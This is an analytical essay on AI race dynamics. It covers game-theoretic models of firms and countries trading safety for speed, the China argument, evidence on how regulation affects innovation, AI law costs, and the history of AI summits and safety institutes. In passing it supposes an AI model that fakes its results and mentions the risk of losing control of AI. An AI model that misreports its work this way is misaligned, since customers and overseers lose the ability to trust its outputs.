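*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

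Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if this is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams were only half as hostile, the risk would be zero.

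Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With the same values, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

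### What happens when more firms enter

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a June 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. The firms place enormous value on being first, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it.

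The paper finds that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

An invented example, simpler than the Chicago model, shows why. Each of n firms puts a share s of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability s. A safe win pays the winner V, and a disaster costs every firm D. Firm i therefore expects

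(sᵢ/S)(1 − sᵢ)V − RD,

where S is the sum of all the firms' speeds and R is the overall risk of disaster. When no firm can gain by changing its own choice, they all choose

s = (n − 1)V / ((2n − 1)V + nD).

The table gives the results for V = D = 1.

| Firms | Risk of disaster (%) | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 31 | −0.24 |

Suppose two firms agree to spend at most 10% of their effort on speed. They are still equally likely to win, the risk halves, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.35. But if one firm then raises its share to 15%, it wins 60% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.38 while the other's falls to 0.23. The other firm's best reply is to raise its own share to about 18%, and further replies bring both back to 20%.

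The example's biggest omission is the value of getting AI's benefits earlier. Suppose the race takes five years at 20% and ten years at 10%. Each firm would still prefer the cap unless it discounted the future by more than about 12% a year. But a patient who needs an AI-designed drug in year six would lose from the delay. The firms' payoffs omit this loss, as well as the harm a disaster would do to people outside the firms, so the cap that is best for the firms may not be best for the public.

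The example also assumes that safety work does nothing for speed or for the value of the product. But preference training improved the product, so a company had reason to do it even in a race. The example fits catastrophic risks better. Trout cites stories of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that companies neglect these risks, but the stories don't show how much more the firms would have tested without rivals.

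### The value of a believable promise

A company can sometimes gain by limiting itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too (described in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

The two-firm example shows the same effect. If one firm commits to 10% whatever its rival does, the rival's best choice falls from 20% to about 15.5%, because it has less to fear from losing and doesn't need to go as fast to win. The committed firm expects 0.22 and its rival 0.38, both more than the 0.20 each would get from racing freely. The rival gains more, which may be one reason firms hesitate to go first.

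This works only if the rival believes the commitment. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team about a year after promising computing power for its work, and a competitor would be unwise to slow down in response to a promise like that. Binding rules are more credible because a company can't withdraw from them when it falls behind.

The same reasoning gives companies a motive to ask for regulation. Vance asked whether their request was a "Trojan Horse". Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But we can't infer any particular company's motives from the model, because a large firm that wanted to keep small rivals out would also ask for rules. It would also welcome the paper's finding that fewer competitors can make the race safer.

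### Racing at a loss

The Chicago paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In the invented example, each of ten firms expects to lose 0.24. A firm that quit would expect to lose 0.31, because the other nine would carry on and a disaster would still harm it. If all ten cut their speed to 5%, each would expect to gain 0.045, but no firm can make that happen alone. Each firm's expected payoff turns negative when the number of firms exceeds 2 + V/D. A larger prize (V) therefore allows more firms to race before they all expect to lose.

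Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. In a market with few firms, extra computing power can make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work alongside their other research, so restricting chips could backfire. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public project could help, partly by encouraging private developers to slow down.

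*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. In the invented example, by contrast, raising D from 1 to 10 lowers the risk with two firms from 20% to about 4%, because each firm's own caution reduces the chance of disaster. Much therefore depends on what developers believe. A company that thinks its rivals will build something equally dangerous anyway has little reason to hold back, however great the danger. Better safety research could weaken that belief by showing that a careful developer gets a safer system.

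### Whether a rival has stopped

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Each advance brings more profit and more risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

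While the risk is low, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. Once it is high enough, each wants to stop if, and only if, the other does too. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a ceiling where the proportional gain in profit from a further advance equals the risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the ceiling is

(1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

Here β is how fast profit grows with a firm's own technology, γ is how strongly a technical lead shifts market share, λ₀ is the initial risk and κ is how fast the risk grows. With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling is about 1.0 if a lead has no effect on market share (γ = 0), and about 3.5 if γ = 1. Rivalry can therefore lead firms to develop the technology to a much more dangerous level, even when both are rational and fully informed.

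If firms take a long time to learn that a rival has stopped, a race to disaster can become self-sustaining. They always stop eventually if they find out quickly enough, but they pass the ceiling by an amount comparable to the delay. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different information. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how strong their rivals are, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspection system that could confirm a halt without revealing how close each developer was to success would be safer than one that disclosed everything. But in reality a company that stops can often start again, which makes a pause easier to agree to and easier to break.

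In some models, more competition doesn't always mean more danger. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Polborn, a co-author of the Chicago paper, found in an earlier model (2025) that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional ones reduce recklessness. The conclusion that rivalry weakens safety is fairly robust, but the effect of adding companies beyond the second depends on the assumptions.

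### From companies to countries

A national law can solve this problem among a country's own companies by holding them all to the same limit, but it can't bind companies abroad. This is the basis of the China argument, which is that if the United States slows down, China won't, and the United States will lose its lead and any influence over how the technology develops.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people who favour racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It could instead be a coordination game, in which each country prefers to slow down if the other does too. The invented payoffs below are for one country, and the other faces the same payoffs. Higher numbers are better.

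| | Prisoner's dilemma: rival slows | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Coordination: rival slows | Coordination: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so only a penalty could stop it. In the coordination game, it would race only out of fear that its rival would, and reliable inspection might be enough to prevent that. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the same two players can move from something like a prisoner's dilemma to something like a coordination game as the danger grows. Governments might therefore come to want an agreement that they reject today.

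Fear alone can keep a race going. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country that speeds up as a precaution helps create the threat it feared.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that there is a national race, because American and Chinese companies share supply chains and customers choose products from both. This describes much of the AI market well, but countries can trade heavily and still compete over military technology.

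### Abiri's three assumptions

Supporters of what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice think each month gained in the AI race is worth more than any reduction in risk from oversight, and they would make rules only after winning. Abiri disputes all three assumptions behind this view.

The first assumption is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and nearly twelve times the private investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, openly available models and researchers who change employers.

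These figures show that China could catch up while the United States was racing, but they don't show what would have happened if the United States had slowed down. A lead of 1.7% would be easy to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly answer this concern by arguing that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too.

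The second assumption is that safety rules slow development enough to matter. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often don't, though his evidence comes mostly from other industries. He also argues that Chinese developers have rules to follow too. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But the Chinese government had already dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft, and Abiri sees the same competitive reasoning there as in Washington.

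The third assumption is that reaching the frontier first, with few safeguards, makes a country safer. Abiri expects the opposite, because dangerous capabilities spread. A model that helps its developer's government find software flaws may help criminals or a rival a few months later. In the longer term, he worries about biological weapons, and then about AI that nobody can control. The spread of capabilities is his strongest argument against racing without safeguards, but it is weaker against racing with good ones, since a country could try to stay ahead while protecting its models from theft and misuse.

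### How much a few months are worth

China's best models are still close behind America's. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Mozilla put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but many of the best open models are Chinese.

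Benchmarks may understate how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at least four months behind and probably six. He based this partly on the model's benchmark results being better than its likely performance in practice. The gap also varies by ability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Amodei in May put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later and scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks, but it was far behind in a British test of its cyber abilities, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

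A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose capability, on some useful scale, doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's advantage is then

2^(L/T).

A four-month lead makes a developer 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Mowshowitz similarly writes that the gap is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". A government with a large enough advantage might be able to disable a rival's systems before the rival caught up.

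Abiri concedes that sacrificing oversight might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. He responds to the argument that self-improving AI could bring such benefits by pointing to nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, where he thinks early rules gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. The comparison doesn't refute the argument, because none of those technologies did the research for its own next generation.

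His better answer is the risk of losing control. If capability doubled every month, a two-month safety test would set the leader back two doublings, but skipping it would mean relying on a system four times as capable as the last one anyone had tested. Faster progress therefore makes the delay from safety work a bigger setback, but also makes the work more valuable. The leader's advantage is also less certain than the formula suggests, because followers get AI research assistants too. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but this would imply a growing lead only if Chinese developers had much less help from their own models.

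A country can also use its lead to improve safety. When every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. A leader four months ahead could spend two of them on testing and still be ahead, if it knew the size of its lead and didn't try to extend it instead.

Many safety measures wouldn't shorten the lead. Anthropic's researchers could keep working on later models while Claude Fable 5 waited for its safeguards, and in Gan's model, extra safety research can use computing power taken from serving customers rather than from capability research. The China argument is therefore weak against funding safety research. It is somewhat stronger against testing before release, which can cost a company revenue it would have spent on its next model. It is strongest against limits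 on training, because each month of delay they caused would shorten the lead by a month unless China accepted them too.

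## What safety rules do to innovation

People who argue that caution would make a country lose its lead assume that rules slow companies down. AI laws are too new for anyone to know by how much. But governments have regulated pollution, medicines and personal data for years, and economists have studied how companies responded.

### The Porter hypothesis

Companies often object that environmental rules raise their costs and help foreign rivals. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that a well-designed rule can prompt innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

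Porter and van der Linde argued that companies overlook ways to save money by cutting pollution because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. This was their reply to the objection that companies would already be cutting pollution if it saved money. They cited a US government programme that advised companies on efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of the upgrades paid for themselves within two years, but the companies made them only after joining the programme.

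One of their examples is the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts that faced closure for breaking the limits on its wastewater. A treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that cleaned and reused its water, which saved more than $115,000 a year. The purified water was also 40 times cleaner than the city's, so the plating improved and Robbins rejected fewer pieces.

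Porter and van der Linde thought such results depended on how governments wrote the rules. They said regulators should set a goal and let companies choose the method, reward continual improvement, and leave as little uncertainty as possible. They also thought strict rules could work better than lax ones, because a company can meet a lax rule by adding a filter, but a strict one may force it to redesign the process.

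The hypothesis has two forms. If complying costs a company C and the innovations it prompts are worth B to the company, the weak form claims only that B > 0, while the strong form claims that in many cases

B > C.

Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies, and conceded that nobody had counted how often such savings occur. Their reasoning also fits pollution better than much of AI safety. Pollution is often material that a company paid for and then wasted, so reducing it can save money. A developer that stops its model from helping someone build a biological weapon doesn't save money this way. The closest parallel in AI is probably a rule on reliability, since a model that fakes its results wastes its customers' money.

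### What later studies found

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed two decades of research and found good support for the weak form. For example, Europe's carbon market, which makes large polluters hold a permit for each tonne they emit, raised low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by 30% relative to a comparison group. They found little support for the strong form. The innovations helped companies but didn't appear to be worth more than the rules cost them. Another review, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, described the evidence as still conflicting.

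Some of the new innovation also replaced other innovation. When fuel prices rose, carmakers did more research on electric and hybrid cars but cut research on combustion engines by almost as much. Other studies found no such displacement. An AI law could similarly produce more safety inventions without producing more inventions overall. That would be a success for someone who wanted to change the direction of research, but a drawback for someone who wanted more innovation of every kind.

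The losses were mostly modest. In the largest study of American factories that Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed, productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting plants in counties with strict air rules, and nearly all of the fall came in the first year. New companies sometimes fared worse than existing ones. The 1990 amendments to US air pollution law didn't raise cement makers' running costs, but certification and testing added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new plant. Similarly, a testing requirement that an established AI developer barely notices could keep a newcomer out.

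### French companies just below 50 employees

Some of the most careful evidence that regulation harms innovation comes from French labour law. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this sudden increase in obligations as a test. If regulation discourages invention, companies just below the threshold should innovate less, because a successful invention would make them grow past it.

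They found a sharp drop in the share of innovating companies just below 50 employees. Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, so they also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies usually innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the national effect. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The evidence for the drop near the threshold is stronger than for the national figure, which depends on the model's assumptions.

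The loss was confined to incremental patents. A company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for an invention big enough to make crossing worthwhile. The rules that applied above the threshold were mostly labour rules, so we can't infer from their effect on innovation what compulsory testing would do to an AI developer. The study is more informative about thresholds, which many AI laws also use.

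### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

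Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss mattered little, as one of the researchers explained in the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*. The fall in new apps was more serious. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so they also gave up on some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number launched. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

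Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, dispute that the GDPR caused the drop in apps on Google Play. Google was removing outdated and poor-quality apps around the same time, and 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied there too. Europe also provided less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law removed a third of the world's apps.

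This is a strong objection to the figure for apps that disappeared. It is weaker against the fall in new apps, though Google had also changed how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The GDPR clearly stopped some products, but nearly half is probably too high an estimate of the fall it caused. Apps also became less intrusive after the law, partly continuing an earlier trend, and the estimated loss to consumers doesn't count the value of that privacy.

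### Whether rules explain Europe's lag

Vance told the Paris summit that Europe's digital rules had left it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Bradford argues that Europe's lag has deeper causes. Bradford points out that European companies face a market divided by language and national law, and have less access to investors willing to fund risky businesses. European bankruptcy laws are harsher on founders who fail, and the United States has been much better at attracting skilled immigrants.

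The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR took effect, so that law can't explain how they got ahead. If Bradford is right, Europe wouldn't catch up by repealing its digital rules.

But the rules may still do harm. A law that reduced innovation by 5% would do real damage, even if a shortage of investment did far more. Europe's other disadvantages could also make its rules more harmful, because a company with little money has less to spend on lawyers.

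### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator that decides whether to approve a product can let a harmful one through or hold back a good one. Medicines are the standard example. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The disaster led to a 1962 law that critics blamed for delaying new drugs, a problem known as the "drug lag".

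Eguiluz and colleagues use thalidomide to argue that regulation is the foundation of innovation, but the case illustrates only the first error. To decide how much testing is worthwhile, a regulator has to count the second as well. Suppose a new drug has a probability q of being harmful, and a harmful drug would kill H people before doctors noticed. A test takes t years and catches a fraction d of harmful drugs. If a good drug saves B lives a year, and the test never rejects a good one, testing saves more lives than it costs when

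qdH > (1 − q)Bt.

With invented values of q = 10%, d = 80%, H = 20,000 and B = 1,000, a one-year test prevents 1,600 deaths on average, while the delay causes 900. If the same test took two years, the delay would cause 1,800 deaths, and the regulator should approve the drug without the test.

Drug regulators have a reason to worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a useful one. The families of people killed by an approved drug know whom to blame, but the families of people who die waiting for a drug rarely learn that it would have saved them. Regulators may therefore be too cautious.

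AI developers have the opposite incentive to drug regulators when they make the release decision themselves. They earn revenue from releasing a model early, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A person can therefore believe both that drug regulators are too slow and that AI companies release models too quickly.

The values are also much harder to estimate for a frontier model. Researchers can count side effects in a drug trial, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe or how often tests would catch the danger. H is also higher because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a regulator can order a drug off the market. The benefits could be very large too, particularly if the model speeds up medical research, which would make each month of delay more harmful. Better safety research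 would help with both errors by raising d and reducing t.

### What AI laws cost

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission estimated that users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

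The Center for Data Innovation, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, published a much higher estimate the same year of €31 billion over five years for the European economy and up to €400,000 for a small company with a high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the think tank had applied an upper estimate too widely, because most AI systems wouldn't be high-risk and many companies already did some of what the law required.

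These are forecasts of what a draft law would cost, and it had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so we can learn little from them about frontier developers. In other industries, early forecasts have usually been too high. Porter and van der Linde describe a study of pulp and paper in which companies predicted costs of $16.40 a ton and paid $4 to $5.50. They say forecasts run high because they come from companies opposed to the rule and assume nobody will find a cheaper way to comply. However, forecasts of compliance costs also leave out products that companies never launch, which were the main loss in the study of apps.

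Paperwork may be the smaller part of the AI Act's burden. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) distinguishes procedural duties, such as keeping records, from substantive ones, such as making a system accurate, explainable and subject to human oversight. Substantive duties cost more and can rule out some AI techniques altogether. Herbosch, a legal scholar, also argues that a company can obey the Act and still face claims under national liability and discrimination law. Such a company pays for compliance without gaining much legal certainty.

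California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Herbosch thinks both laws impose little beyond what is necessary. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect transparency and reporting duties to have a "negligible impact on innovation". Neither view is a measurement, but both are reasonable because the leading developers had already published safety plans voluntarily.

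The same compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. As a hypothetical example, suppose compliance takes 20 employees who cost $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. If Josh You's estimate for one quarter holds for a whole year, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and the compliance team would add about 0.025% to that. The same team would cost 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, and half of revenue at a startup with $20 million.

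No one has yet reliably measured how any of these laws has affected investment, the number of new AI companies or release dates. The clearest reported delay is in China, where the security assessment held up Baidu's chatbot for six months, but that is one product under a law that also controls political content. The effect of SB 53 will be hard to measure because the law covers nearly every leading American developer, which leaves no similar group of unregulated companies for comparison. Janßen and colleagues had the same problem with the GDPR, which applied to any developer that handled Europeans' data, wherever it was based.

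### Sparing small companies

The simplest way to limit a law's cost is to exempt companies below a certain size. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue therefore avoids most of the expense.

The French evidence suggests that a threshold can discourage companies near it from growing. The effect may be weaker in AI, where a successful developer's revenue can double in a year and quickly pass the threshold. Lawmakers could also phase in the duties so that one more sale or employee doesn't trigger them all at once.

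An exemption for small companies can miss serious harm because a company's revenue is not a reliable measure of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory could train a highly capable model before it had many customers. The computing threshold helps, but it becomes less effective as researchers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power. A small company could also remove the safeguards from a powerful model that someone else has released.

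The RAISE Act requires safeguards against events that cause at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold keeps the law focused on catastrophes but leaves lesser harms, such as fraud and biased hiring, to other laws.

### Disclosure and records

Rules that only require companies to disclose information leave them free to choose their technology. Porter and van der Linde cite an American law that made more than 20,000 factories publish their releases of about 320 toxic chemicals. The law did not limit those releases, but such reporting often led companies to cut pollution, sometimes while lowering their costs.

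Disclosure rules would require AI developers to pay staff to prepare reports, which might reveal useful information to rivals. The larger weakness is that a company can disclose a danger and release the model anyway. A developer also may not know that its model has a dangerous ability, whereas a factory can measure the chemicals it releases. Disclosure works best when someone else, such as a customer or regulator, can understand the report and act on it.

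Herbosch proposes that developers document how their systems perform, how they tested them and what they did to improve them, and he would connect these records to existing law. He calls this a "Pareto principle" for AI regulation, after the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of the results.

His proposal would help courts decide whether a developer was negligent. Under a formula that American judges use, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

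cost of precaution < reduction in probability × size of harm.

Suppose a $2 million test would have lowered the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so the company should have run the test. An injured person usually can't prove this without knowing which tests the company ran and what it learned. Good records would provide that evidence, and developers would know in advance that a court might read them.

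This is probably the best value of the low-cost designs for ordinary accidents, where an identifiable victim can sue. It is less useful against catastrophes, because courts act after the harm and a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. A regulator could use the same records to spot a danger earlier, but only if it had experts to read them and the power to intervene.

### Private inspectors

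Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that private organisations should check whether developers' safety claims are true. He names METR and Apollo Research as early examples of such organisations. He would combine their checks with national transparency rules and government testing for threats to national security.

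Ball rejects a licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration. He argues that frontier AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to handle, and that the industry or its opponents could put political pressure on the agency. Private inspectors could specialise, and a government could replace a poor one more easily than reform an agency.

Companies would have to pay for inspections, directly or through taxes, and give outsiders access to confidential systems. Ball doesn't estimate the cost, but it would probably be small for a frontier developer, since the inspections would be more like financial audits than drug trials.

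However, an inspector who checks only whether a company keeps its promises will pass a company that promised very little. Developers who can choose and pay their own inspectors may also prefer lenient ones. Governments could reduce both problems by setting minimum safety standards and assigning the inspectors. This would give officials back some of the power that Ball wants to spread out, though much less than a licensing agency would have.

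### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would put a price on risk. Suppose a developer had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. An insurer that covered the full loss would need to charge at least $100 million a year. If a new safeguard halved the chance, the premium could fall by $50 million, so the developer would have a reason to pay for the safeguard even if its customers didn't care.

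Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays when things go wrong, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge riskier companies more, make them pay part of any loss, inspect their work, or refuse to cover them. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

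Trout's proposed compulsory insurance would therefore leave routine accidents to the market. He would also bar a developer from buying it from an insurer it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

The premiums could be far higher than the cost of keeping records, and a small developer might not be able to pay them. They would also be partly guesswork, since no insurer has data on AI catastrophes. If the true chance in the example were one in 100, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and an insurer that charged $100 million would make a dangerous project look affordable. Policies also have limits, so a developer would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what its policy and its own assets could cover. To prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt both the developer and the insurer, a government would need some way to block the release.

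## How governments have written the framings into institutions, budgets and bills

The US Congress has given no agency the power to block a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. But since 2023, governments have held four summits on AI, set up institutes to test it and drafted many bills. Politicians of nearly every view have put the word "innovation" into the resulting texts, so the money a text provides and the duties it places on developers are a better guide to what it does than the word alone.

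### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. In its declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to support research on frontier safety. They also recommended "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so they were already worried about slowing the industry.

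The next summit, in May 2024, produced the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Its signatories described the three goals as interrelated, which is the complement framing. Leaders also agreed to link their new national safety institutes in a network.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025. The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It included "safe" in a list of qualities AI should have, but made helping innovation thrive a separate priority. Neither the United States nor Britain signed. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did too little on national security, while Vice President Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

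The event was renamed the AI Impact Summit when New Delhi hosted it in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, which also included skills, access to computing and economic growth. The United States and Britain both endorsed the summit's declaration.

These changes are limited evidence of governments' priorities, because the declarations are not binding and each host chose themes that suited it. But the safety institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes themselves are better evidence because governments have to pay for them.

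### Britain pays for security

The British government built its AI Safety Institute out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Observers took the change to mean that the institute wouldn't deal with subjects such as biased algorithms or free speech, which are part of AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. The institute still tests the most powerful models before release.

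In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million). Ministers argued that Britain would benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This argument treats safety research as a complement to innovation across the whole economy, and doesn't depend on the research improving any company's product.

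The trade association techUK had asked for the increase and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Technology companies are unlikely to lobby for a body they expect to slow them down. However, the institute has no power to license models, so their support is weak evidence of how they would react to compulsory testing.

The security package came to more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity. Work more closely connected with adoption received less support. techUK pointed out that the government's plan to develop outside firms that check AI products has no dedicated funding. This would have been an obvious place to spend if ministers had mainly wanted to reassure cautious customers. They were probably more worried about attacks, and used economic arguments to justify the cost of preventing them.

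### The American institute becomes a center

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He wanted the center to evaluate AI systems and enhance American innovation. His department also told it to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

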